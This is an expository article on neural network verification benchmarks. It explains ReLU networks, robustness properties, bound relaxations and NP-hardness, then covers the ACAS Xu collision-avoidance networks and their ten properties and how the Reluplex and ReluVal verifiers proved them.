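# ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as benchmarks for neural network verification

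## What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a statement about how a neural network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing runs the network on some thousands of inputs and counts the errors, whereas a verifier analyses all the inputs in the set at once, usually infinitely many. If it proves the statement, no input in the set can violate it. For about a decade, researchers have tested and ranked verifiers on three families of small networks. The ACAS Xu networks recommend how an unmanned aircraft should turn when another aircraft comes close. The MNIST networks sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes, and the CIFAR-10 networks do the same for small colour photographs.

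All of these networks are tiny compared with the systems people use today. Their use as benchmarks makes more sense once you know what a proof about a network involves and how fast the work grows with its size.

### Networks and properties

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The activation function that matters here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with two hidden layers computes

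f(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and deeper networks nest further in the same way. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. A neuron is active when the number going into its ReLU is positive, and inactive otherwise. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, fit the same scheme, with matrices that contain many zeros and repeated entries.

For a fixed set of active neurons, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network computes one affine function, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. It divides the input space into flat-sided regions and applies a different affine function on each. Most of the methods that follow use this structure, but it also makes verification difficult because there can be an enormous number of regions.

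A property of a network f consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs that meet a condition. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the early methods, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) state the property as an implication, "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y". A counterexample is an x in X whose output is outside Y.

Finding a property worth proving is harder than it sounds. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can write down in mathematics which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a network. What one can write down is that small changes to a particular picture leave the answer alone. This is local robustness. Let fⱼ(x) be the score the network gives to class j, and let k be the class it assigns to an image x₀. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

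fₖ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every class j ≠ k and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The ℓ∞ norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single entry, so every pixel may change independently by up to ε. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a radius of 2/255 lets each pixel shift by up to two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The permitted inputs form a box, which linear inequalities can describe exactly. With ten classes, a verifier must prove that nine differences fₖ − fⱼ are positive.

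Robustness in this sense requires only that the network's label stay constant, not that it be correct, so a network that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere.

A network with one input and two neurons is small enough to check by hand:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

An example property is that y never exceeds 0.6. The output stays at 0 until x reaches 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its maximum is 0.5, so the property holds. This is easy to see on a graph of y against x, but no such graph is available for a network with hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons.

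### Verdicts and attacks

Every property either holds or is violated, but a verifier may also answer "unknown" or run out of time. Many solvers search for a counterexample, and their answers refer to that search. In the annual verifier competition, the specification file describes what a counterexample would look like (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). "Unsat" therefore means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds, and "sat" means that the property is violated.

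A verifier is sound if it never reports that a violated property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance correctly. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. All the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues are sound, and several give up completeness for speed.

An attack searches for a counterexample using relatively little computation. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the input set and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that moves the output fastest towards a violation, pulling the point back if it has left the set. An input that breaks the property disproves it, and anyone can check this by running the network on that input.

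If an attack finds no counterexample, the property may still be false. Suppose the property of the two-neuron network had been y ≤ 0.45. Only inputs strictly between 0.45 and 0.55 violate it, which is one twentieth of the permitted range. An attack that starts at a negative x never moves, because the output is flat there and the gradient is zero. Ten random samples miss all the violating inputs about 60 per cent of the time. This example has only one input dimension, while an image has hundreds or thousands. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) groups attacks with testing because neither can guarantee that errors are absent.

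### Bounds, relaxations and splitting

To prove y ≤ 0.6, a verifier needs an upper bound on y that holds for every permitted x. The crudest way to get one is to compute the range of each neuron's output in turn. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The second neuron receives x − 0.5, which lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5]. These ranges allow y to be as large as 1 − 2 · 0 = 1, so the bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6.

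Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. It allows ReLU(x) to be 1 while ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0, even though the first requires x = 1 and the second requires x to be at most 0.5.

A better bound keeps the link to x. Take a ReLU with input z somewhere between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, and call its output a. Plotted over that range, the ReLU is a bent line: flat along the floor from l to 0, then rising at 45 degrees to the point (u, u). Draw a straight line from the left end, (l, 0), to the right end, (u, u). The bent line and the straight line enclose a triangle, and three inequalities describe it:

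a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation. A relaxation is a simpler set that contains everything the network can do, along with some things it cannot. Here the verifier allows any pair of input and output values in the triangle, though the real neuron's values always lie on the bent line.

In the example, the first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so its output a₁ is at most (x + 1)/2. The second neuron's output a₂ is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. Since y = a₁ − 2a₂, the worst case makes a₁ as large and a₂ as small as the triangles allow. (*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) treats an expression of exactly this form the same way, with an upper line for the positive term and a lower line for the negative one.) That gives

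y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5),

which rises until x = 0.5 and falls afterwards. Its peak is 0.75.

For a whole network, these inequalities together form a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. Linear bound propagation methods are faster because they pass linear bounds from layer to layer instead of solving the linear program.

A bound's tightness is how close it comes to the true extreme value. The interval bound overshoots the true maximum of 0.5 by 0.5, and the triangle bound overshoots it by 0.25. The triangle bound is tight enough to prove y ≤ 0.8. For y ≤ 0.6 the verifier returns "unknown", because the violating value of 0.75 arises only in the relaxation, which allows a₁ to be 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the real ReLU outputs 0.5.

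Some relaxations are tighter than the triangle, which uses only the single number that enters a neuron's ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) uses all the values that feed into that number, and describes the tightest convex relaxation of one neuron when those values range over a box. The full description can require exponentially many inequalities, but the paper's algorithm finds the ones it needs in linear time. This relaxation would not help with the two-neuron network, where each neuron has just one input.

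Splitting the problem into cases does help. In the example both neurons are unstable, meaning that the ReLU's input can be negative or positive within the set being checked. Only unstable neurons need a triangle, because a stable neuron either copies its input across the whole set or outputs zero across the whole set. So the verifier picks the first neuron and treats the two signs of its input separately.

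Suppose x ≤ 0. Then the first neuron outputs 0, and the second neuron's input is between −1.5 and −0.5, so it outputs 0 as well. This one split has made both neurons stable, and y is exactly 0. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The second neuron is still unstable, but its lower bounds give y ≤ x − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5), which peaks at 0.5. In both cases y stays below 0.6, so the property holds.

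In branch and bound, the verifier first computes a bound. If the bound doesn't decide the problem, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, continuing until it has decided every case or found a counterexample. Once the splits have made every neuron stable, the network is affine on the remaining piece and a linear program finds the exact maximum, so branch and bound is complete given enough time.

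Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits a verifier needs. In the half where x ≥ 0, interval bounds still give y ≤ 1. A verifier that used only intervals could prove the property by dividing the range of x, but it would need at least three pieces, for example with cuts at 0.6 and 0.8, where the triangle needed two. The difference is small here, but in a network with n unstable neurons, splitting can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that the naive version of this search does become unmanageably large in practice. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. Much of the history of verifiers has involved trading the tightness of bounds against the time needed to compute them.

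### Why nobody expects a method that is always fast

The explosion is probably unavoidable, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and no known algorithm solves them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without ReLUs the problem is no longer hard, because the network is affine and, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes, the question is a linear program.

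Katz and colleagues gave the original proof of NP-completeness, and Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of it. One half has to show that a solution is easy to check. The original proof used the counterexample itself as the solution to check, but didn't show that one can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active, which reduces the problem to a linear program. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

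The other half shows that a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses of three literals each, where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation, and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. Bollig uses this one:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and represents "not X" by 1 − x. For a clause with literal values p, q and r, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). The result is 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The ReLU stops a clause with two or three true literals from counting more than once. The network then adds up the clause values. The sum equals 3 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, as it does with X₂ and X₃ both true.

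One loose end remains, because a network accepts any real number, and an input of 0.4 is neither true nor false. The gadget that Katz and colleagues added to rule out such values does not do so: with a small enough tolerance it lets through every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5,

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Ask a verifier whether any input makes all these gadgets output 0 and the clause sum equal 3, and its answer tells you whether the formula is satisfiable.

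Proving that a property holds means showing that no input violates it, which is a coNP-complete problem. A user can quickly check a "violated" verdict because it comes with a counterexample, but no known form of evidence for "holds" is always short. Local robustness is no easier than the general case, because *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that several robustness problems in the ℓ∞ norm are coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

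Verification remains hard under many of the restrictions on networks that theorists have tried. Sälzer and Lange showed that it is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is also NP-complete for deep networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, though it becomes easy with one neuron per layer. The brute-force method lists all of a network's linear regions. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer, its running time grows like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, which is 10⁴⁰ for ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard conjecture about 3-SAT, no method does essentially better in all cases.

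The hardness of exact verification also does not depend on finely tuned weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network after random noise is added to all its weights and biases.

### Why the field needed shared test networks

All of these theorems concern worst-case networks. Soltanalian says that the result does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues hoped such networks would be easier, and their experiments partly supported this, since the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. So theory cannot predict whether a verifier will finish on a particular trained network or show which of two verifiers is better. The answer can also change with the property, as it did above when the bound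 went from y ≤ 0.8 to y ≤ 0.6. A claim that a tool proves nine out of ten properties within a minute means little until another team can run its own tool on the same networks and properties with the same time limit. Ladner and colleagues call each combination of network, property and time limit an instance, and a set of related instances a benchmark. Sharing benchmarks also helps expose bugs. The true answer to an instance is generally not known in advance, but if two verifiers contradict each other on it, at least one of them has a bug.

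The state of early verification tools shaped what the field needed from its test networks. The networks had to be public so that others could repeat the results. They also had to be small, because a benchmark on which every tool times out can't be used to rank the tools. When Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017, dedicated tools had managed only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The networks had to use only ReLU activations, because exact case-splitting relies on each neuron having just two linear pieces. Finally, they needed properties that mattered to people outside the field. This was the hardest requirement to meet, since anyone can invent an inequality about a random network, but proving it is of no use to anyone. Katz and colleagues found candidates in a prototype for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding.

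## The ACAS Xu networks and the first proofs about them

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is meant to succeed TCAS, the system all large commercial aircraft must carry today. The original design looked up its advice in a table, and the neural networks began as an attempt to shrink that table enough to store it on an aircraft.

### From a score table to 45 networks

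The designers of ACAS Xu modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem in which both near-collisions and needless alerts carry a cost. Solving it by dynamic programming gave them a table with a score for every possible action in every situation. Seven quantities describe a situation. If the aircraft carrying the system is the "ownship" and the other one is the "intruder", they are:

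- the distance from the ownship to the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder lies, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

There are five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the ownship can continue as it is. The other four are instructions to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second).

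The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, leaving 120 million situations with five scores each. These 600 million numbers take up about 2.4 gigabytes. Any modern computer can store this, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on older equipment. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimate that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

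In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) tried two ways of shrinking the table. They merged parts that were nearly identical or mirror images of each other, which produced tables of 173 to 813 megabytes, depending on how much error they tolerated. They also trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. A network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the original table's size.

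The best and second-best advisories often have almost the same score, so even a network that copies the scores accurately on average can reverse their order and change what the aircraft does. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with an asymmetric error measure, which penalises an error more heavily if it makes the best advisory look worse or one of the others look better. With ordinary squared error, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories 72 to 74 per cent of the time. The asymmetric measure raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent.

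In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network gave fewer alerts than the table it had learned from and reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision from 1.55 to 1.27 in 10,000. One likely reason is that the table rounds every real situation to the nearest stored one, while the network's output varies smoothly between stored situations. But the network's preferred advisory differed from the table's in about 2 per cent of the stored situations, and nobody had checked the infinitely many situations in between.

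Speed was the remaining problem, because computing an advisory with the network took about 50 times as long as looking it up in the table. The system may have to handle 30 intruders at once, which means hundreds of network evaluations within the one second between advisories. The solution was to train many small networks, each covering one part of the table, and to run only the one that applies. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until loss of vertical separation (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds). Katz and colleagues label each network by these two values, so N₂,₃ is the network for the second previous advisory (weak left) and the third time (5 seconds).

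The two quantities that select the network are not among its inputs, which leaves five. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, gives their full ranges: a distance of 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), two angles from −π to π, an ownship speed of 100 to 1,200 feet per second and an intruder speed of 0 to 1,200 feet per second. Each benchmark network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, one score per advisory. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

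Each network has 13,305 parameters. The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases, the next five layers have 50 × 50 weights and 50 biases each, and the output layer has 50 × 5 weights and 5 biases. The 45 networks together have just under 600,000 parameters, about as many as the single large network they replaced.

Anyone using the networks should check which ones they have. The 2018 paper by Julian and colleagues describes slightly smaller networks than the benchmark ones, with 45 neurons per layer and about 11,000 parameters each. The benchmark networks also come in two versions, and MathWorks warns that the version used in the verifier competition needs its inputs and outputs shifted and rescaled. A property stated in feet and radians has to be converted before it can be checked on that version.

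### The ten properties

Simulation cannot rule out bad advisories across a continuous input space, so Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for a verifier to try to prove. They wanted to show that the networks do not advise unnecessary turns, give only the right advisory in regions where one advisory is right, and do not advise strong turns when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time.

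| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks tested in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the worst score | 36 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, flying towards the ownship | Anything except clear of conflict | 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | Anything except clear of conflict | 42 |
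| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 |

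Behind each description is a precise set of inputs. Property 1 covers every input with

distance ≥ 55,947.691 feet, ownship speed ≥ 1,145 feet per second, intruder speed ≤ 60 feet per second.

The intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and moves no faster than a car in town, while the ownship flies at more than 1,250 kilometres per hour. Both angles are unrestricted, so the intruder can be in any direction from the ownship and have any heading.

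Property 3 is much narrower. Its input set is

The input region covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, angles to the intruder of −0.06 to 0.06, relative headings of at least 3.10, ownship speeds of at least 980, and intruder speeds of at least 960.

A relative heading of π (about 3.14) means that the intruder is flying in exactly the opposite direction, so the property covers head-on encounters, with a few degrees of leeway. If the aircraft were at the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second. The property therefore tests whether the network reacts at all, and proving it does not show that the reaction would come in time.

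At the other extreme, property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs and requires that network N₁,₉ never advise a strong turn.

The last column of the table adds up to 171 instances, but the standard benchmark has 186. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the benchmark checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, as the original researchers did in later work, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. This gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances.

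The 15 extra instances come from networks that Katz and colleagues left out. They tested property 2 only on networks whose previous advisory was a turn, which excluded nine. For properties 3 and 4, they each time excluded the three networks where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and vertical separation will last at least another minute, presumably because there is no hurry to turn yet. These 15 instances are still good tests of a verifier, but a violation on one of them isn't necessarily a fault in the network.

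### How Reluplex works

To prove the properties, Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex". Simplex is the standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It assigns a value to every variable and keeps the equations true, but lets some values fall outside their bounds. At each step it moves one such variable back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true, which may push another variable out of bounds. It repeats this until either every variable is within its bounds, which gives a solution, or some variable is out of bounds and no adjustment of the others can bring it back, which means the system has no solution.

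Everything in a ReLU network fits this scheme except the ReLUs. Splitting on all of them in advance would create up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, b for its input and f for its output. Linear equations connect each b to the f values of the previous layer. Each pair should also satisfy f = max(0, b), but Reluplex allows temporary violations, just as simplex temporarily allows a variable to be outside its bounds. An ACAS Xu network written this way has 305 equations and 610 variables, which represent its inputs, outputs and ReLU pairs.

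The algorithm searches for an input that violates the property. For property 3, the input ranges become bounds on the five input variables, and four inequalities require the clear-of-conflict score to be no higher than any of the other four scores.

1. Use simplex steps to bring every variable within its bounds.
2. Look for a ReLU pair that breaks f = max(0, b). If there is none, the values describe a real computation of the network, so the input is a counterexample and the property is violated.
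3. If there is a broken pair, repair it by changing f to match b, or b to match f, and go back to step 1.
4. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case with b ≤ 0 and a case with b ≥ 0, and search each one separately.
5. If simplex finds that a case has no solution, abandon it and go back to the last split with an untried case. If every case fails, the property holds.

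The limit of five repairs has no theoretical significance, but it worked well in experiments. Some limit is necessary because repairs could otherwise go on forever. With a limit, Reluplex eventually splits every ReLU that keeps needing repair. Once it has split them all, only ordinary simplex problems remain, so the algorithm is complete.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two hidden neurons, which computes

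y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, and every variable starts at 0.

The output is too low, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5. To keep y = f₁ + f₂ true, it also raises f₁ to 0.5. All the bounds and equations now hold, but the first neuron receives 0 and outputs 0.5, which a ReLU cannot do. Reluplex repairs this by raising b₁ to 0.5. Because b₁ = x, x must also rise to 0.5, and because b₂ = −x, b₂ falls to −0.5. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and outputs 0. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex has found it without splitting.

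Proving that no solution exists takes more work, and Reluplex does it by tightening bounds during the search. Suppose the question were instead whether y can reach 1.5. Since x is between 0 and 1, b₁ is between 0 and 1 and b₂ is between −1 and 0. The first neuron therefore copies its input and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1. This contradicts y ≥ 1.5, so the search ends with no solution.

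On the ACAS Xu networks, each split narrows the bounds on one neuron, which often determines whether neurons in later layers are active or inactive. Katz and colleagues frequently found that after splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds fixed all the rest. This is the main reason the search covers far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases.

Reluplex also uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the last three immediately instead of trying their other halves.

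The algorithm is sound in theory, but the program uses floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors, because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 simplex steps that rearrange the equations, the program measures the accumulated error and rebuilds the equations from the originals if it exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. Rounding errors are mainly a problem for "holds" verdicts, which come with no counterexample to check.

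### What Reluplex proved

Besides the dedicated tools, which could handle only about 20 hidden neurons, methods for checking local robustness already existed, but they avoided the difficulty. One considered only neighbourhoods so small that no ReLU changes state, and another checked a finite grid of points and assumed that the network was also robust between them.

General-purpose solvers could accept the ACAS Xu problems as input. Katz and colleagues tested five of them, along with Reluplex, on eight simple problems involving two of the networks. Each problem was to determine whether an output could reach a given value, which it always could. With a time limit of four hours, CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the problems, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds each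 and the other in 93 seconds.

According to its logs, Gurobi was fast whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out whenever it could not. But the encoding put it at a disadvantage. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two yes-or-no variables, one for each state, and used a very large constant to switch inequalities on and off. Optimisers like Gurobi start by letting such variables take fractional values. With a very large constant, setting both to one half lets the neuron output almost any non-negative number, so Gurobi began with extremely loose bounds. The test is therefore weak evidence about how well such optimisers would do with a better encoding.

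For the ten properties, Reluplex ran alone. The table gives the time and the number of case splits for the instances that it decided.

| Property | Holds | Violated | Timed out | Hours | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
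| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

In all, Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 instances, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. The decided instances took 244 hours. The hardest property, the first, needed an average of 37,000 splits per proved network, far fewer than the worst case.

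The size of the input set explains some of the differences in proof time. The box for property 1 covers about 8,000 times as large a share of the input space as the box for property 3, and its proofs took 2.7 hours on average, against 11 minutes for property 3. Reluplex could not resolve property 7, which covers the whole space. But property 9 has a box about as small as property 3's, and its proof for a single network took more than a day. Part of the reason may be that property 9 requires one advisory to rank above all four others, so there are four ways to violate it and the verifier has to exclude each of them. Property 3 only requires that some advisory rank above clear of conflict.

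Property 2 was violated on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Each of the 35 has an input for which carrying on straight gets the worst score of all five advisories, even though the intruder is slow and more than 17 kilometres away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which was a turn for every network in this test. It seems fairer to call the property badly chosen than to call the 35 networks faulty. Someone had to examine the counterexamples to make that judgement, since the verifier only checks a network against the property it is given.

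Reluplex found a defect when checking property 8, which covers an intruder behind the ownship and to its right, flying in roughly the same direction, with 100 seconds left before vertical separation is lost. The previous advisory was weak left, so the network should either continue it or declare the ownship clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input where the network does neither and disagrees with the original table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

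They also tested local robustness, using one of the networks, five arbitrary inputs and five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. If the inputs are scaled to a range of one, as they were for training, a radius of 0.1 is a large disturbance, about 6,000 feet of distance or 36 degrees of angle. The advisory stayed the same at every radius around three of the inputs. Around the other two, it could change at a radius of 0.05 but not at 0.025.

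The proof times rose steeply with the radius. For the fifth input, Reluplex took 6 seconds at 0.01, about 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. A larger box leaves more neurons unstable, so Reluplex has to consider more cases. Counterexamples could be much quicker to find. For the first input, finding one took 24 seconds at 0.05.

Katz and colleagues also considered global robustness, which requires that nearby inputs produce similar scores throughout the input space. Checking it takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search covers the whole input space instead of a small box. Reluplex could check this only for small networks, so the ten hand-written properties remained the strongest statements anyone had proved about the ACAS Xu networks.

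### Why these networks became the standard

*ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a VeriVITAL tutorial by the developers of the verifier NNV, calls ACAS Xu "the canonical benchmark for neural network verification." The networks had an unusual combination of advantages.

The ACAS Xu networks came from engineers with a practical problem, and people who knew nothing about verification could see why the properties mattered. For example, a drone should not be told to carry on when another aircraft is coming straight at it. That appeal has limits, because the networks were early prototypes and each property concerns a single advisory, not whether the aircraft avoid each other in flight. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, point out that most of the research the system inspired is also limited to single advisories.

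The properties also cover whole regions of the input space. Property 1, for example, covers all distant, slow intruders, whereas a proof of local robustness covers only the inputs near a single point. Researchers could write such properties because the networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. For image classifiers, they have to use local robustness instead.

Katz and colleagues also put their program and experiments online. Some of the 2017 problems took minutes to solve, others took days, and five remained unsolved, so a new verifier could solve the easier ones and still show progress on the harder ones.

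Kaulen and colleagues report that the competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 instances, so that the whole benchmark fits into six hours. In 2017, Reluplex averaged more than 116 seconds per instance on every property it could decide.

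## How the ACAS Xu benchmark came to be fully solved

In 2017, Reluplex took about ten days of computing time on the instances it could decide and left five undecided. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each decided all 186 instances, most in under five seconds. Better hardware explains part of the change. Much of the rest comes from two techniques that benefit from the networks having only five inputs, a fact Reluplex makes little use of.

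### Cutting up the input box

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, a verifier that uses no solver. ReluVal computes bounds on the outputs for the whole box of permitted inputs. If the bounds are too loose to decide the property, it cuts the box in half and tries again on each half.

Plain interval arithmetic gives such loose bounds that this would take an enormous number of cuts. ReluVal therefore uses symbolic intervals, which are bounds written as formulas in the inputs. Wang and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, the distance x to an intruder (between 4 and 6) and its angle of approach y (between 1 and 5). One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20.

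Plain intervals put the first neuron between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so the output could be as high as 27 − 5 = 22. That proves nothing. With formulas, the output is

(2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y,

which is at most 16, so the property holds. Plain intervals can also prove it after one cut. For y between 1 and 3 they give an upper bound of 16, and for y between 3 and 5 they give 20.

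Both neurons in this example are always active. When a neuron is unstable, ReluVal replaces its lower formula with 0 and usually replaces its upper formula with a constant, the largest value the formula can take. This gives looser bounds than the triangle relaxation, but splitting the input box makes up for it. In the two-neuron network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5) with x between −1 and 1, both neurons are unstable, so the upper bound is 1, no better than with plain intervals. ReluVal can tighten it by splitting the box at 0. For x below 0, both neurons are inactive and y is 0. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is still unstable and the bound is still 1, so this half is split again at 0.5. The output is x between 0 and 0.5 and 1 − x between 0.5 and 1, so the three boxes together give the exact maximum of 0.5. Smaller boxes tend to have fewer unstable neurons,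 and in a box with none the symbolic bounds are exact.

The full procedure is:

1. Compute symbolic bounds for the box. If they prove the property, the box is finished.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the midpoint of the box. If the output breaks the property, the midpoint is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, halve the box along one input and return to step 1 with each half.

To choose the input in step 3, ReluVal bounds how steeply the output can change with each input, multiplies that bound by the width of the input's range, and picks the input with the largest product. If the output only rises or only falls as an input increases, ReluVal checks that input's two end values and doesn't need to cut its range.

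When Wang and colleagues measured how much each part contributed, they found that symbolic intervals halved the average depth of the tree of cuts and reduced the running time by 99.99 per cent compared with plain intervals. The running time fell much more than the depth because the number of boxes can double at every level. Halving the depth from 20 levels to 10, for example, reduces the maximum number of boxes at the bottom from about a million to about a thousand.

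Splitting the input range also shows where a network goes wrong. In one test, network N₄,₁ should have advised a strong right turn at every distance from 400 to 10,000 feet, with the other four inputs fixed. ReluVal split this range into about 262,000 pieces and proved that the advice is correct up to 6,402 feet. Every piece beyond that contained a violation, except one that ReluVal could not decide.

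### Why this fails for images

Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs once gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and doing so three times gives 32,768, which is still manageable. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving each pixel's range just once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 237 digits. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the number of boxes has 925 digits.

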